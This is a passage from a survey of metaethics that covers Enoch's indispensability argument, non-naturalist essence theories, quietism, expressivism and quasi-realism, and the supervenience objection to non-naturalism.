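Enoch replies that explanation faces the same problem, since we have no prior guarantee that the world suits creatures who look for explanations. But an explanation that mentions electrons is correct only if electrons exist, so anyone who accepts the explanation as true has already accepted electrons. Ana's deliberation seems to require only that she believe in normative truths, and she could complete it even if that belief were false. Enoch can rightly say that her deliberation would then fail in its aim, but this gives her a reason to hope that there are normative truths, not evidence that there are. Worsnip, in *Explanatory Indispensability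 and Deliberative Indispensability*, also argues that the analogy fails, and that someone could accept arguments from explanation without accepting Enoch's.

In *Zetetic Indispensability and Epistemic Justification*, Kelley rebuilds the argument to avoid this problem. Kelley argues that creatures like us need to believe in robust normative facts in order to inquire successfully, and that this need justifies the belief. Successful inquiry is more closely connected to truth than deliberation is. But the new argument assumes that good inquirers must believe in irreducible facts about reasons, and Heathwood's suggestion that reasons for belief are just facts about probability would undermine that premise.

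### Whether deliberation needs irreducible truths

Suppose Ana accepts Railton's theory, on which natural facts about people and their circumstances determine what is good for them. She can still weigh her options, make mistakes and try to correct them. McPherson and Plunkett especially doubt that deliberation requires more than belief in a naturalist theory like this. They also think Enoch faces a dilemma he has raised against other philosophers. If deliberation means only thinking about what to do, it is hard to give up but may not require irreducible truths. If it means searching for irreducible truths about reasons, it does require them, but a person could rationally give it up and think about what to do in some other way.

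Expressivists offer Ana another option. According to Allan Gibbard, judging that you ought to do something in certain circumstances is planning to do it if you are ever in them. Ana would then be deciding what to do, not trying to discover a special kind of fact. FitzPatrick objects that someone who thinks God ought to have prevented the 2010 earthquake in Haiti is surely not planning for the possibility of being God at the time. This is a good objection to Gibbard's account of judgments about others, but it doesn't help Enoch much, because planning is a much more natural description of what Ana is doing.

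In *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, Clarke-Doane (2026) argues that knowing the facts about what we ought to do does not settle what to do. Ana might learn that she ought to stay and still face the practical question of whether to stay. Enoch could reply that a rational person would regard the question as closed. But if normative knowledge is neither necessary nor sufficient for settling deliberation, as Clarke-Doane suggests, Enoch's fourth premise is doubtful. This is the premise naturalists and expressivists have most reason to reject, and Enoch can defend it only by showing that every rival account fails.

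### From reasons to morality

Even if the argument succeeds, it does not show that there are any moral facts. Ana could deliberate on the assumption that only her own interests give her reasons. Her father's needs would then matter only so far as his suffering upset her. Enoch accepts that he needs a further step. He argues that someone who already believes in irreducible truths about reasons has lost the main motive for rejecting moral ones, since the objection that such truths would be strange applies to both. But an egoist may still have other grounds for doubting that other people's interests give reasons.

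Enoch's book also contains a separate argument about morality itself. If two friends disagree about whether to play tennis or see a film, each should give both preferences equal weight and look for a fair compromise. But if one of them wants to torment a dog, the other need not compromise. Enoch thinks that if moral judgments only reported or expressed preferences, we should settle moral conflicts as impartially as the one about tennis. The example works well against the crudest kind of subjectivism, but an expressivist can reply that the friend who refuses is expressing opposition to cruelty that does not depend on anybody's preferences, including their own.

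### The theory in The Moral Universe

Enoch's arguments give reasons to believe in robust normative facts but do not explain what such facts are like. In *The Moral Universe* (2024), Bengson, Cuneo and Shafer-Landau try to supply a theory that does. They start with claims that they think any account of morality should explain, such as the claim that moral demands do not lapse just because someone wishes they would. They then build a theory to explain these claims, rather than setting out to refute their rivals.

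Bengson and colleagues rely mainly on the notion of essence, or what it is to be a certain thing. Having three sides is part of the essence of a triangle, but being drawn in red ink is not. They define non-naturalism as the view that normativity is an ineliminable part of the essence of at least some moral properties. In their view, any account that uses no normative notions, such as a hedonist's account of goodness purely in terms of pleasure, must leave out part of what at least some moral properties are.

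Terence Cuneo and Russ Shafer-Landau use essences to explain why morality is objective. They think the moral status of certain kinds of act is part of what those acts are. This supports a set of necessary moral truths that they call fixed points, for instance that it is wrong to harm people simply because of how they look, and that parents must protect their children from lethal danger. Because these truths come from the natures of the acts, they don't depend on anyone's approval.

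Bengson and colleagues appeal to the worth of things such as a person's well-being to explain the authority of morality. We can treat what has worth in ways that do or do not befit it. Mocking someone in agony is unbefitting, however much the mocker enjoys it, and this gives the mocker a categorical reason to stop. The idea resembles the "fitness" of Samuel Clarke, whom they count among their predecessors. But Mackie used Clarke's relation as his example of something too strange to believe in. The theory shows how worth, fittingness and reasons might be connected, but someone who doubts that there are categorical reasons is likely to doubt that anything is befitting in this sense.

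They also discuss a bolder thesis, which they call Enchantment, that normativity is part of the essence of some non-moral things too. If it were part of what pain is, for example, the creation story would be misleading, because God could not finish making pain and add its badness afterwards. The placement problem would then rest on a picture of the world that leaves too much out. A naturalist will ask for evidence of this normativity, since scientists seem able to study pain without assuming it.

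The claim about fixed points has been criticized the longest. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau (2014), in *The moral fixed points*, argued that these are conceptual truths that must belong to any moral system for beings like us. Ingram, in *The Moral Fixed Points*, gives the example that the concept of being wrong includes its applying to the slaughter of a fellow person for recreation. On this view, an error theorist who denied this would not fully grasp the concept. Evers and Streumer (2016), in *Are the Moral Fixed Points Conceptual Truths?*, reply that error theorists need not lack that grasp. An error theorist can agree that if anything is wrong, recreational slaughter is, just as a chemist who knows that there is no phlogiston can agree that, by definition, burning bodies would release it.

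According to Evers and Streumer, the 2014 view included non-natural moral concepts and truths but no non-natural moral facts. *The Moral Universe* also defends moral facts, which it bases on the essences of acts and properties as well as concepts. This makes it a more straightforward answer to Mackie, but he could still deny that wrongness is part of the essence of recreational slaughter.

Philosophers discussed the book at a two-day workshop in October 2025. The programme, Harvard University's *Exploring The Moral Universe* (2025), lists talks on why anyone should accept non-naturalism, how people know the fixed points and what explains morality's authority. Matt Bedke's talk was titled "Moral Essence: A God of the Gaps?" The phrase usually refers to bringing in God wherever scientific explanations run out, and essences raise a similar worry. To say that slaughter is wrong because of what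 slaughter is may add little to saying that it is wrong. Every theory stops explaining somewhere, and chemists also explain how water behaves by saying what water is. But they can test that account independently, whereas the main evidence for a moral essence is the moral judgments it is supposed to explain.

### Why anyone should care about non-natural properties

Some critics think non-natural facts would be irrelevant to morality even if they existed. In 1954 P. H. Nowell-Smith compared learning about them to learning about spiral nebulae, which might be fascinating but would not help anyone decide what to do. Christine Korsgaard asked why we should restrict our own interests for the sake of things with a non-natural property that we can say very little about. Jackson argued that if an act will kill many people and save nobody, that is already enough to rule it out, and an extra property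 would add nothing.

Chappell agrees that Ana should care about her father's pain and loneliness and not about an abstract property of goodness, but he denies that non-naturalists must say otherwise. In his view, non-natural properties mark which natural features matter. For example, the natural fact that an act will kill many people is the reason not to do it. It is a further, normative fact that this natural fact counts decisively against the act, and non-naturalists need irreducible properties only to account for normative facts.

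It sometimes makes sense to care about the normative fact. Chappell imagines someone who knows everything about the minds of chickens, including how loosely one moment of a chicken's life is connected to the next, but is unsure whether it would be wrong to kill a happy chicken painlessly. This person wants to know which of those connections matter, and no further fact about chickens will settle it. Wanting to know this is not odd, and Chappell thinks it would be no odder if mattering turned out to be a non-natural property.

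He also thinks that Korsgaard's question seems forceful only because people imagine that they could describe a non-natural property first and evaluate it afterwards, as they could a newly discovered gas. If goodness is purely normative, we can pick it out directly only by thinking of it as good, and "This is good, but is it good?" is not an open question. This fairly describes what non-naturalists believe, but Shamik Dasgupta, whom Hayward quotes, objects that they are not entitled to call any feature of reality "goodness" until they have shown that we should promote it.

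Hayward's own objection is moral. Suppose two people are equally devoted to their partners, but one would stop caring if the partner gained weight. We think worse of that person, even if the weight gain never happens. Hayward argues that non-naturalists accept a similarly objectionable condition on caring about others. Parfit wrote that if there were no irreducibly normative truths, "Nothing would matter." A partner's distress would then not matter, although her feelings and the history of the relationship would be exactly the same. Hayward compares this to a baseball fan who sincerely thinks that nothing matters if the Mets lose.

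A non-naturalist can answer that the basic moral truths are necessary, so the condition could never fail to hold. Hayward replies that we also judge people by their attitudes to impossible cases. For example, it would be wicked to be willing to torture Doctor Who, even though a character who can change the past may be logically impossible. Non-naturalists should also admit that they might one day be persuaded that their theory is false.

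Robust realists can share the intuition behind the objection. In an abstract on PhilArchive, Enoch and Itamar Weinshtock Saadon (2023) describe someone who gives up Orthodox Judaism and regrets the shrimp they could have eaten. That regret makes sense, but it would not make sense for someone who gave up moral realism to regret the fun they could have had hurting people's feelings.

Chappell replies that a non-naturalist who learned that pain has no non-natural properties should give up non-naturalism and keep believing that pain is bad. Similarly, if philosophers who think that consciousness is non-physical learned that everything is physical, they would change their theory of consciousness rather than conclude that nobody is conscious. This is a good answer to the charge of disloyalty, because a person can be much surer that a partner matters than of any theory about what mattering is.

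Hayward foresees an answer of this kind and asks why anyone should believe in non-natural facts if morality could survive without them. The comparison with consciousness suggests there could still be good reasons to, since a theory can be the best one available even if its defenders would know what to do without it. But the answer is a problem for Parfit, who thought only non-natural facts could make things matter, and for Enoch's fourth premise. If Ana learned that there were no irreducibly normative truths, she would presumably keep weighing her father's needs against her career, and it would be hard to tell her that she no longer had any reason to.

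## Views that reject the demand for a place in nature

Derek Parfit agreed with Enoch that there are irreducible moral truths, but he denied that they add anything to the world. In his view, it is true that we ought not to torture animals, but it is a mistake to ask which part of reality contains the wrongness. Philosophers usually call this kind of view quietism. Quietists believe that there are objective moral truths and that only moral argument can support or undermine them.

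Huw Price, Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard also think the placement problem rests on a mistake, but they trace it to an assumption about language. They argue that we look for a thing called wrongness because we assume that the word "wrong" must stand for something. Instead, they try to explain what people use moral words to do. Most quietists offer no such theory of moral language and do not think that moral truths need one.

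### Truths with no ontological weight

In a passage quoted in the blog post *Non-Metaphysical Cognitivism* (2010), Parfit holds that some claims about reasons are "in the strongest sense true" but have "no ontological implications". An ontology is an inventory of what exists. Parfit thinks a complete inventory, even one that covered things outside space and time, could leave out reasons, and people would still have them. He rejected the view that reasons are natural facts because he thought it would make moral claims trivial.

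Parfit's model was arithmetic. Everybody agrees that there is a prime number between 17 and 23, namely 19. Platonists add that numbers really exist, outside space and time, while nominalists deny that any such things exist. Both do arithmetic the same way, and Parfit doubted that it was clear what they disagree about. If arithmetic can be true whichever side is right, perhaps morality can too, in which case Mackie's complaint about strange entities doesn't apply to it.

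Many philosophers find it hard to tell what Parfit's view is. Akhlaghi-Ghaffarokh, in *Non-Realist Cognitivism, Truthmaking, and Ontological Cheating*, quotes his later statement that moral truths do not owe their truth to matching "how things are in some part of reality". "Ontological cheating" is the charge of accepting a set of truths while refusing to say what in the world makes them true. Some truths don't need anything to make them true, such as "There are no unicorns", which is true because of what the world lacks. But "Agony gives everyone a reason to avoid it" is not a claim about what the world lacks. Parfit's comparison with arithmetic is better, though philosophers also disagree about what makes arithmetic true. The comparison shows that morality is not the only subject that raises this problem, but it doesn't explain how claims in either subject can be true without something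 in the world that makes them true.

### Scanlon's domains

T. M. Scanlon gave quietism a more definite form in *Being Realistic About Reasons* (2014). He thinks each subject matter, or "domain", such as arithmetic, physics or reasons for action, has its own standards for settling what is true and what exists. Mathematicians calculate to find out whether there is a prime number between 17 and 23, and physicists run experiments to find out whether there are bosons. Chen (2021), in *From the Location Problem of Normativity to Metaethical Quietism*, applies the idea to a drowning stranger. Whether a passing swimmer has a reason to help is a question for moral reasoning, and the answer is plainly yes. On this view, it follows that reasons exist, so metaphysicians have no further question to settle about whether they do.

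Scanlon adds one condition, that the claims of one domain must not conflict with those of another. Claims about reasons often depend on ordinary facts, so they might seem to risk such a conflict. For example, "Jones has a reason to leave the building, because it is on fire" is false if there is no fire. Wodak (2016), in *Why realists must reject normative quietism*, explains that Scanlon divides such a claim into the natural fact that the building is on fire and the "pure" claim that, if someone is in a burning building, that is a reason for them to leave. The pure claim implies nothing about where there are fires or what causes them, so no discovery in physics could contradict it.

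On this view, the placement problem troubles only people who apply a single standard of existence to everything. Naturalists propose such a standard, and their best evidence for it is the success of science. Chen argues on Scanlon's behalf that science's success is in one domain, the natural world, so it gives no reason to judge numbers or moral reasons by the same standard.

That is a fair reply to someone who assumes naturalism. It works less well against Harman, who did not assume that only physical things exist. He asked what evidence we have for moral principles if their truth never helps to explain why anyone accepts them. Scanlon has to answer that careful moral reasoning is evidence enough, and his answer depends largely on what makes the standards of moral reasoning good ones.

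### Witches, elves and invented reasons

People have had detailed and fairly consistent ways of talking about witches. If a domain needs only a subject matter and some standards, it seems that witches exist too. Scanlon replies that witches are supposed to cause events such as illnesses. Claims about witches therefore conflict with what scientists have discovered about causes, which gives us decisive reason to reject those claims.

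Enoch and McPherson (2016), in *What do you mean "This isn't the question"?*, ask why science should take priority in this conflict. If conflicts between domains are settled by some wider set of standards, then existing by those standards looks much like existing in the ordinary, unrestricted sense that Scanlon wanted to avoid. They also imagine a case without conflict, in which magical elves live in a part of the universe with no causal contact with ours. Nothing scientists find could contradict a consistent account of these elves.

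Scanlon accepts that things can exist this easily. He thinks the only question about such things is whether we have "any reason to be concerned" with them, and we have no reason to be concerned with the elves. His answer is consistent, but most people would say that the elves are made up and that describing them more carefully would not change this. Being told that reasons are as real as the elves would therefore do little to reassure a moral realist.

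Scanlon might avoid this result by saying that protons exist in some weightier sense than elves or reasons. Veluwenkamp (2017), in *Parfit's and Scanlon's Non-Metaphysical Moral Realism as Alethic Pluralism*, interprets both philosophers as holding that scientific truths have ontological implications and that truths in some other domains do not. Wodak reads Scanlon as treating protons and reasons alike, and points out that if Scanlon treated them differently, critics could fairly describe him as a realist about science and an anti-realist about reasons.

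Tristram McPherson's example of "schmeasons" concerns morality more directly. He imagines a community whose members guide their lives by schmeasons, and who have a schmeason to do whatever increases suffering. Their standards are as clear as ours. We can tell them that they have no reason to hurt people, but they can answer that we have no schmeason to stop them. McPherson thinks a realist should be able to explain why reasons have a real authority that schmeasons lack, and he thinks quietists can't explain this.

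Scanlon considers this problem illusory. If the members of the community are making claims about what people have reason to do, those claims are false, because the fact that an act causes suffering counts against it. If they are talking about something else, they are not contradicting us. Chen adds that robust realists are no better off. If reality contained both irreducible reasons and irreducible schmeasons, someone with a complete list of them could still ask which to act on. McPherson's example therefore gives little reason to prefer robust realism to quietism.

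Wodak's example is more troublesome because it concerns reasons themselves. Scanlon holds that pure truths about reasons do not depend on what people have chosen or adopted. But people can create rules of etiquette just by changing their attitudes. Suppose a community adopts the rule that unmarried people must be chaste, and its members start saying that unmarried people have a reason to be chaste. This talk is consistent and contradicts no science. Wodak argues that, by Scanlon's own criterion, they have created a new reason "out of thin air".

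The obvious reply is that the community's claims about etiquette belong to the domain of reasons and are false by its standards. Wodak argues that the problem remains even if etiquette falls within that domain. Scanlon would still have to explain why our standards for reasons are correct and the community's are not. He cannot appeal to the rules of our language, because he denies that these fix the standards of a domain, and he does not want to appeal to a further layer of reality. He can only offer more moral argument, such as the claim that a custom gives people a reason only if following it does some good. Quietists think nothing else could be relevant. They may be right, but then they have asserted that morality is objective without explaining how it could be.

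In *Pragmatist Quietism* (2022), Andrew Sepielli recognises that ethics may seem mysterious if it has no foundation in metaphysics or the philosophy of language. He tries to remove the mystery by describing a wider outlook in which ethics needs no such foundation. Price tries to remove it by explaining why people talk about morality at all.

### Price's two naturalisms

Price distinguishes two ways for a philosopher to defer to science, object naturalism and subject naturalism. Shapiro (2022), in *Price's Subject Naturalism and Liberal Naturalism*, quotes Price's definition of object naturalism, which includes the claim that "all there is is the world studied by science". An object naturalist asks which of the things scientists describe is wrongness. A subject naturalist starts with the people who use moral language and asks why human beings, as natural creatures, came to talk about right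 and wrong.

The order matters because the placement problem, as Price understands it, depends on an assumption about speakers. It arises in these steps:

1. People use the word "wrong" meaningfully.
2. A word is meaningful because it stands for something.
3. Speakers are natural creatures, so the relation between their words and what those words stand for must be a natural relation.
4. So "wrong" stands for something in the natural world.
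5. Nothing that scientists describe looks like wrongness.

Price rejects the second step. He accepts a deflationary theory of truth and reference, on which "'Cruelty is wrong' is true" means no more than "Cruelty is wrong", and "'Wrong' refers to wrongness" is equally trivial. On this theory, scientists don't need to mention a relation of reference to explain how language works, so nobody has to search for the thing that "wrong" refers to.

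He also thinks that different parts of language have different functions. Roughly, for example, it may be appropriate to say "X is good" when one approves of X. If we can explain why people benefit from talking this way, and the explanation is quite unlike the one for talk about electrons, we no longer have a reason to look for goodness among the things physicists study.

Shapiro points out that this removes only one argument for object naturalism. Someone can reject the second step and still believe that everything real is natural, because of the record of science or for the sake of simplicity. Shapiro also notes that explaining when it is appropriate to say something does not show that anything said is true. An error theorist could accept Price's account of "good" and add that nothing is good. Similarly, a historian can explain when chemists thought it appropriate to say that phlogiston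 was escaping, although there was never any phlogiston. So Price also needs to show that moral words have a function they can serve well without referring to any special objects, which "phlogiston" could not.

### Earning the right to talk of moral truth

Expressivists have the most developed account of that job. A. J. Ayer gave an early version in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936). He held that someone who says "Stealing money is wrong" states nothing true or false and only shows disapproval, as if saying "Stealing money!" in a tone of horror. Blackburn and Gibbard kept the idea that moral judgments express something other than a description, which Blackburn takes to be an attitude and Gibbard a plan. Both explain moral judgment by people's feelings and their need to coordinate with each other. Their explanations don't mention wrongness itself, so they don't have to find a place for it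 in nature.

Ayer's version seems to leave out much of what people say about morality. They call moral claims true, wonder whether they have made a moral mistake, and insist that cruelty would be wrong whatever anyone thought. Blackburn's project, quasi-realism, is to show that an expressivist can say all this sincerely, starting only from attitudes.

Truth is the easiest case for expressivists. If "It is true that cruelty is wrong" means no more than "Cruelty is wrong", then anyone with the relevant attitude can assert both. Mark Schroeder has argued that anyone who is an expressivist about moral judgments must hold some similar view of judgments about truth.

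Mind-independence looks much harder. Take the sentence "Cruelty would be wrong even if we all approved of it." Expressivism seems to imply that it is false, because if moral judgments come from our attitudes, changing the attitudes should change what is wrong. But that confuses expressing an attitude with reporting one. A person who said "Cruelty is wrong" and meant "We disapprove of cruelty" would have to agree that cruelty would stop being wrong if we approved. An expressivist understands the sentence differently:

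1. Imagine a world where everyone, including us, enjoys watching cats burn.
2. Ask what attitude to take, here and now, towards what happens in that world.
3. We disapprove of it because of what the cats suffer, and the crowd's approval does not make them suffer less.
4. "Cruelty would be wrong even if we all approved of it" expresses this disapproval, so we can sincerely assert it.

Gibbard can give a parallel account. People can plan for situations in which their outlook has changed, and a decent person plans not to be cruel even if they come to enjoy it. By contrast, we do not object to people driving on the right in an imagined Britain where everyone has agreed to do so, which is why we say that the wrongness of driving on the right depends on what people accept. For Blackburn, the claim that wrongness is independent of our minds is itself a moral claim. Someone who denied it about cruelty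 would be expressing the nasty attitude that cruelty is fine when it is popular.

A realist may be dissatisfied with this, because they wanted to know what makes cruelty wrong, not how we feel about an imaginary crowd. The quasi-realist can answer that the animal's pain makes it wrong. If the realist wants an answer from a standpoint outside all moral attitudes, Blackburn replies that there is no such standpoint.

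In 2007, Andy Egan pointed out a problem with Blackburn's account. Blackburn had suggested that when I worry that one of my moral views is mistaken, I am worrying that I would give it up if my outlook improved, for instance if I learned more or became more sympathetic. If one of my views would survive every such improvement, then on this account it seems that the view cannot be mistaken. Yet I can think that someone else's equally stable view is mistaken, so I have a protection against error that I deny to everyone else. A quasi-realist can answer that I may also doubt whether the changes I count as improvements really are improvements. This removes my special protection, but the quasi-realist then has to explain that further doubt in terms of attitudes.

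### Moral words inside longer sentences

Peter Geach raised a more technical objection, which he traced to the logician Gottlob Frege. He gave this example in 1965:

1. If tormenting the cat is bad, getting your little brother to do it is bad.
2. Tormenting the cat is bad.
3. So getting your little brother to torment the cat is bad.

The argument is obviously valid. A person who asserts the second line expresses disapproval of tormenting the cat. But a person can assert the first line without disapproving of tormenting the cat, so "bad" cannot get its meaning in that line by expressing disapproval. If the word means something different in the two lines, the argument equivocates and is not valid after all.

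In *Spreading the Word* (1984), Blackburn proposed that the first premise expresses disapproval of combining two attitudes: disapproving of tormenting the cat and not disapproving of getting your brother to do it. Anyone who accepts both premises but rejects the conclusion then has a combination of attitudes that they disapprove of. Critics replied that this is not a contradiction, just as people who smoke while disapproving of smoking are weak or hypocritical but do not contradict themselves.

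Gibbard's solution comes closer to ordinary logic. He imagines complete plans, each settling what to do in every possible situation, and treats a moral judgment as ruling some of them out. Calling an act bad rules out every plan that permits it. The first premise rules out plans that forbid tormenting the cat but permit getting your brother to do it. The second rules out plans that permit tormenting the cat. Every remaining plan forbids getting your brother to do it, as the conclusion requires.

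This works if we can assume that forbidding and permitting the same act are inconsistent. Nicholas Unwin showed in 1999 why that assumption needs a defence. Someone who judges that tormenting the cat is *not* bad must be expressing some third attitude, perhaps tolerance. The judgment is more than a lack of disapproval, since a person who has never considered the matter also lacks it, and it is not disapproval of leaving the cat alone. Expressivists therefore have to explain why tolerance and disapproval of the same act contradict each other. Gibbard takes it as basic that people can disagree in their plans, as they can in their beliefs. Realists have a simpler explanation, because on their view the two judgments describe the act in incompatible ways. The embedding problem has not refuted expressivism, but expressivists have had to do a great deal of work to recover logic that realists can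 take for granted.

### Whether quasi-realism is still different from realism

Suppose the quasi-realist succeeds completely. If "It is true that cruelty is wrong" adds nothing to "Cruelty is wrong", perhaps "It is a fact that cruelty is wrong" and "Cruelty has the property of being wrong" add nothing either. Expressivists can then assert every sentence that realists once used to state their view, but can no longer state their own with sentences such as "There are no moral facts." James Dreier called this difficulty "creeping minimalism" in 2004.

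Dreier suggested that realists and expressivists differ in how they explain moral thought. To explain what it is to believe that cruelty is wrong, a realist has to mention wrongness, since the belief is about that property. An expressivist mentions only attitudes or plans, and introduces "wrongness" later as a word that people with those attitudes find useful. Nobody offers a similar explanation of beliefs about protons without mentioning protons. This seems the best available way to tell the two views apart. It also preserves expressivism's advantage over robust realism, because an expressivist can explain why we make moral judgments, and why those judgments respect supervenience, without adding anything to what science describes.

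The same test is awkward for quietists. Enoch and McPherson observe that Scanlon and Parfit agree with quasi-realists that moral truths need no special ontology, but reject the expressivist account of moral judgments. That account made the quasi-realists' claim about ontology believable. Akhlaghi-Ghaffarokh (2021), in *Anything but Quiet*, doubts that quietists share a single theory, or that "quasi-realism" clearly names one, so the boundary between quietism and quasi-realism may depend on which philosophers one compares.

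Sharon Street argued in 2011 that quasi-realists face a dilemma. If they say that cruelty would be wrong whatever attitudes evolution had given us, they should explain, as realists should, why evolution happened to give us the right ones. If they say that no explanation is needed because there is nothing for our attitudes to match, they have stopped imitating the realist. Quasi-realists usually reply by appealing to morality itself, saying that evolution led us to care about suffering and that suffering does matter. Street objects that people with quite different attitudes could defend theirs in the same way.

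Although Blackburn speaks of moral truth, he agrees with Mackie that no demands on our conduct are built into the world independently of human concerns. Mackie thought that we assume there are such demands when we make ordinary moral judgments, and that the judgments are therefore mistaken. Blackburn replied in 1985 that if we dropped this assumption and used moral words only to express and discuss our attitudes, we would go on arguing, criticising and changing our minds much as we do now. He concluded that it is hard to see where the mistake in our present practice lies. His quasi-realism allows us to say that cruelty is objectively wrong, but it does not give moral truths an authority independent of human concerns.

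## Why moral facts cannot differ unless natural facts differ

Naturalists, non-naturalists and expressivists nearly all accept that two things cannot differ morally without differing in some natural way. They disagree about why. Many philosophers think non-naturalists cannot explain it, and some consider this the most serious problem for non-naturalism.

It seems impossible for a world to match ours in every natural detail and differ only in that the 1994 genocide in Rwanda was not wrong there. In that world, the same people would kill the same victims, with the same weapons and motives, and the survivors would grieve exactly as they do here. If the killing was wrong here, it would be wrong there too, unless something else about it was different. *Ethical Non-naturalism and the Metaphysics of Supervenience* (McPherson, 2011) uses a similar case.

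The same is true of less terrible acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* describes a bank manager who wrongly embezzles a client's money. A second theft with the same sum, method, breach of trust and consequences could not be right. It would be odd if every such impossibility were a separate fact, so it is reasonable to accept a general thesis that covers them all. Henry Sidgwick gave a further reason to accept it. He thought that we may have to accept some physical facts without explanation, but that we cannot accept unexplained variation in what is right and wrong.

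### Stating the thesis

The thesis that the moral supervenes on the natural has a local and a global form. The local form concerns individual things, such as acts or people. Fogal and Risberg (2019), in *The Metaphysics of Moral Explanations*, put it in symbols, with M for the moral properties, N for the natural ones and □ for "necessarily":

(∀F in M)(∀x)[Fx → (∃G in N)(Gx & □(∀y)(Gy → Fy))]

In words, if anything has a moral property F, it also has some natural property G such that, necessarily, everything that has G has F. If F is the wrongness of the manager's theft, G might be a complete natural description of the theft and its circumstances. Without the □, the thesis would allow rightness to go with maximising happiness in one possible world and with keeping promises in another, and so would allow the two versions of Rwanda.

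According to the global form, any two possible worlds with the same pattern of natural properties also have the same pattern of moral properties. This claim is modest because it requires only that worlds that differ morally also differ naturally in some way, without specifying which natural differences matter. As McPherson notes, it would even allow the moral status of the genocide to depend on the position of an atom on Mars.

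"Cannot differ" also has two readings. On the conceptual reading, anyone who calls one of two exactly similar acts right and the other wrong has misunderstood the words, like someone who talks about a married bachelor. On the metaphysical reading, the nature of moral properties makes such a difference impossible. Similarly, an atom of gold cannot have 80 protons, although a person could think otherwise and still understand the word "gold". Most philosophers who discuss supervenience accept the conceptual reading. But some philosophers who clearly understand moral words have argued against supervenience, which is a reason to doubt that the meanings of those words make it true.

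Nicholas Sturgeon raised a problem with the word "natural". If there could be gods who torment each other, two worlds might be alike in every natural respect and still differ morally because of what the gods did. McPherson therefore allows the underlying difference to be in any property except those that involve the irreducible moral properties non-naturalists believe in. Naturalists and non-naturalists can both accept this version. If we leave the gods aside, it is simpler to keep speaking of natural properties.

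### From Mackie to Blackburn

People say that an act is wrong because it is cruel. Mackie asked what this "because" stands for, since the meaning of "cruel" does not guarantee that a cruel act is wrong. His question asks non-naturalists for an explanation, but it does not show that they cannot give one. Simon Blackburn turned it into an argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs roughly as follows:

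1. It is a conceptual truth that acts with the same complete natural description have the same moral properties.
2. No natural description conceptually entails a moral one. For example, someone who denies that maximising happiness is always right may be mistaken, but has not misunderstood the word "right".
3. So, as far as our concepts go, an act with natural description N could be wrong, and an act with that description could also be not wrong.
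4. But our concepts rule out a world that contains both acts.
5. Realists have no good explanation for this ban on mixed worlds.

If an N-act could either be wrong or not, we would expect to be able to imagine one N-act that is wrong and another that is not. Some naturalists can explain why we cannot. They can say that the concept of wrongness implies that wrongness is some natural property, and that we have to discover which one. Our concepts then leave open whether N-acts are wrong, but guarantee that either all of them are or none are.

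A non-naturalist might answer that we use moral words only for properties that supervene on natural ones. McPherson replies that I could announce that "kat" refers to cats and that, by definition, all kats wear hats, but my definition wouldn't put hats on any cats. Similarly, a rule for using the word "wrong" cannot make a non-natural property supervene on natural ones. The rule might determine which properties count as moral, but we would still need to know how any non-natural property could qualify.

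### McPherson's argument

McPherson therefore states the problem without any claim about concepts:

1. The moral supervenes on the natural, as a matter of metaphysical necessity.
2. Non-naturalists must treat this as an unexplained necessary connection between properties of fundamentally different kinds.
3. If a theory requires unexplained necessary connections of this sort, that counts significantly against it.
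4. So supervenience counts significantly against non-naturalism.

The third premise is a cautious version of Hume's dictum, the doctrine that there are no necessary connections between distinct things. Being red and being square are unrelated properties, so we expect that things could have both, just one, or neither. If somebody claimed that no red thing could be square, we would want to know why. The dictum is hard to defend, because being scarlet and being red are different properties and yet everything scarlet must be red. McPherson's version does not apply to scarlet and red, because they are properties of the same general kind. It also allows necessary connections that have an explanation. Those without one count against a theory, but the theory's advantages could outweigh them.

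The second premise looks the most vulnerable, because even very different properties can be connected in a way we can explain. McPherson supports the premise by arguing that each explanation non-naturalists have offered fails.

### Why naturalists have an easier task

If wrongness is the same property as, say, causing needless suffering, then two worlds in which the same acts cause the same needless suffering also contain the same wrong acts. This follows because there is only one property, so no link between separate moral and natural properties is needed.

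Naturalists who deny that wrongness is identical to any single physical or psychological property can give a different explanation. McPherson uses the example of a drinks machine, which can be made of steel, plastic or mud brick as long as it takes money and supplies a drink. But a perfect physical duplicate of a working machine, under the same laws of nature, must also be a drinks machine, because it will do the same thing when someone puts in a coin. Cornell realists, who understand goodness through its causes and effects, can say something similar about it.

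Ridge argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that naturalists may have less of an advantage than this suggests. Naturalists have explained why moral properties depend on natural ones. But it seems at least as clear that moral properties depend on non-moral ones. Since naturalists think that some natural properties are moral, they may still have to explain why those properties depend on the non-moral ones.

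A hedonist who identifies goodness with pleasure has to count pleasure as a moral property. If pleasure were a basic feature of the world, as some philosophers think conscious experiences are, two worlds could be identical except in how much pleasure they contained. They would differ in goodness without differing in any non-moral way. The hedonist can accept this result or try to explain how pleasure depends on the brain. That explanation would be difficult, but everyone who thinks pleasure depends on the brain needs one. So Ridge's point reduces the naturalists' advantage but doesn't remove it.

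Fogal and Risberg object that identifying moral properties with natural ones explains supervenience but undermines moral explanations. If being right is the same thing as maximising happiness, it is hard to see how an act could be right because it maximises happiness, since nothing explains itself. A naturalist can reply that we also say "Joe is a bachelor because he is an unmarried man" to explain what being a bachelor consists in. Fogal and Risberg think moral explanations do more than this. Their objection is a problem for the simplest identity theories, but it does not give non-naturalists an explanation of supervenience.

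### Constitution and moral laws

In *Moral Realism* (2003), Shafer-Landau explains supervenience by saying that the natural features of a particular theft fully constitute its wrongness. Ridge replies that this does not yet explain why every exact duplicate of the theft must also be wrong. The bronze that constitutes a statue could have constituted a heap of coins instead, so it isn't clear why natural features that constitute wrongness in one case must do so in every other. They would have to if wrongness were identical to those features, but Shafer-Landau denies that it is.

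He compares his view with theories on which physical states realise mental ones. McPherson answers that the best examples of this relation, such as the drinks machine, involve causes. We can see why a certain arrangement of parts takes coins and supplies drinks. Non-naturalists usually think that moral and natural properties are far less alike than a machine and its parts. Parfit said they differ as much as rivers and sonnets do.

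David Enoch appealed in 2011 to basic norms that hold in every possible world. On this view, whether a particular act is wrong depends on its natural features and on these norms. Suppose one norm is that causing needless suffering is wrong. Two naturally identical acts cause the same suffering, and the norm could not have been different, so if one act is wrong, the other must be too. Fogal and Risberg defend a general version of this explanation, which they call "Divide & Conquer", and criticise Enoch for saying little about what norms are or how they explain particular moral facts.

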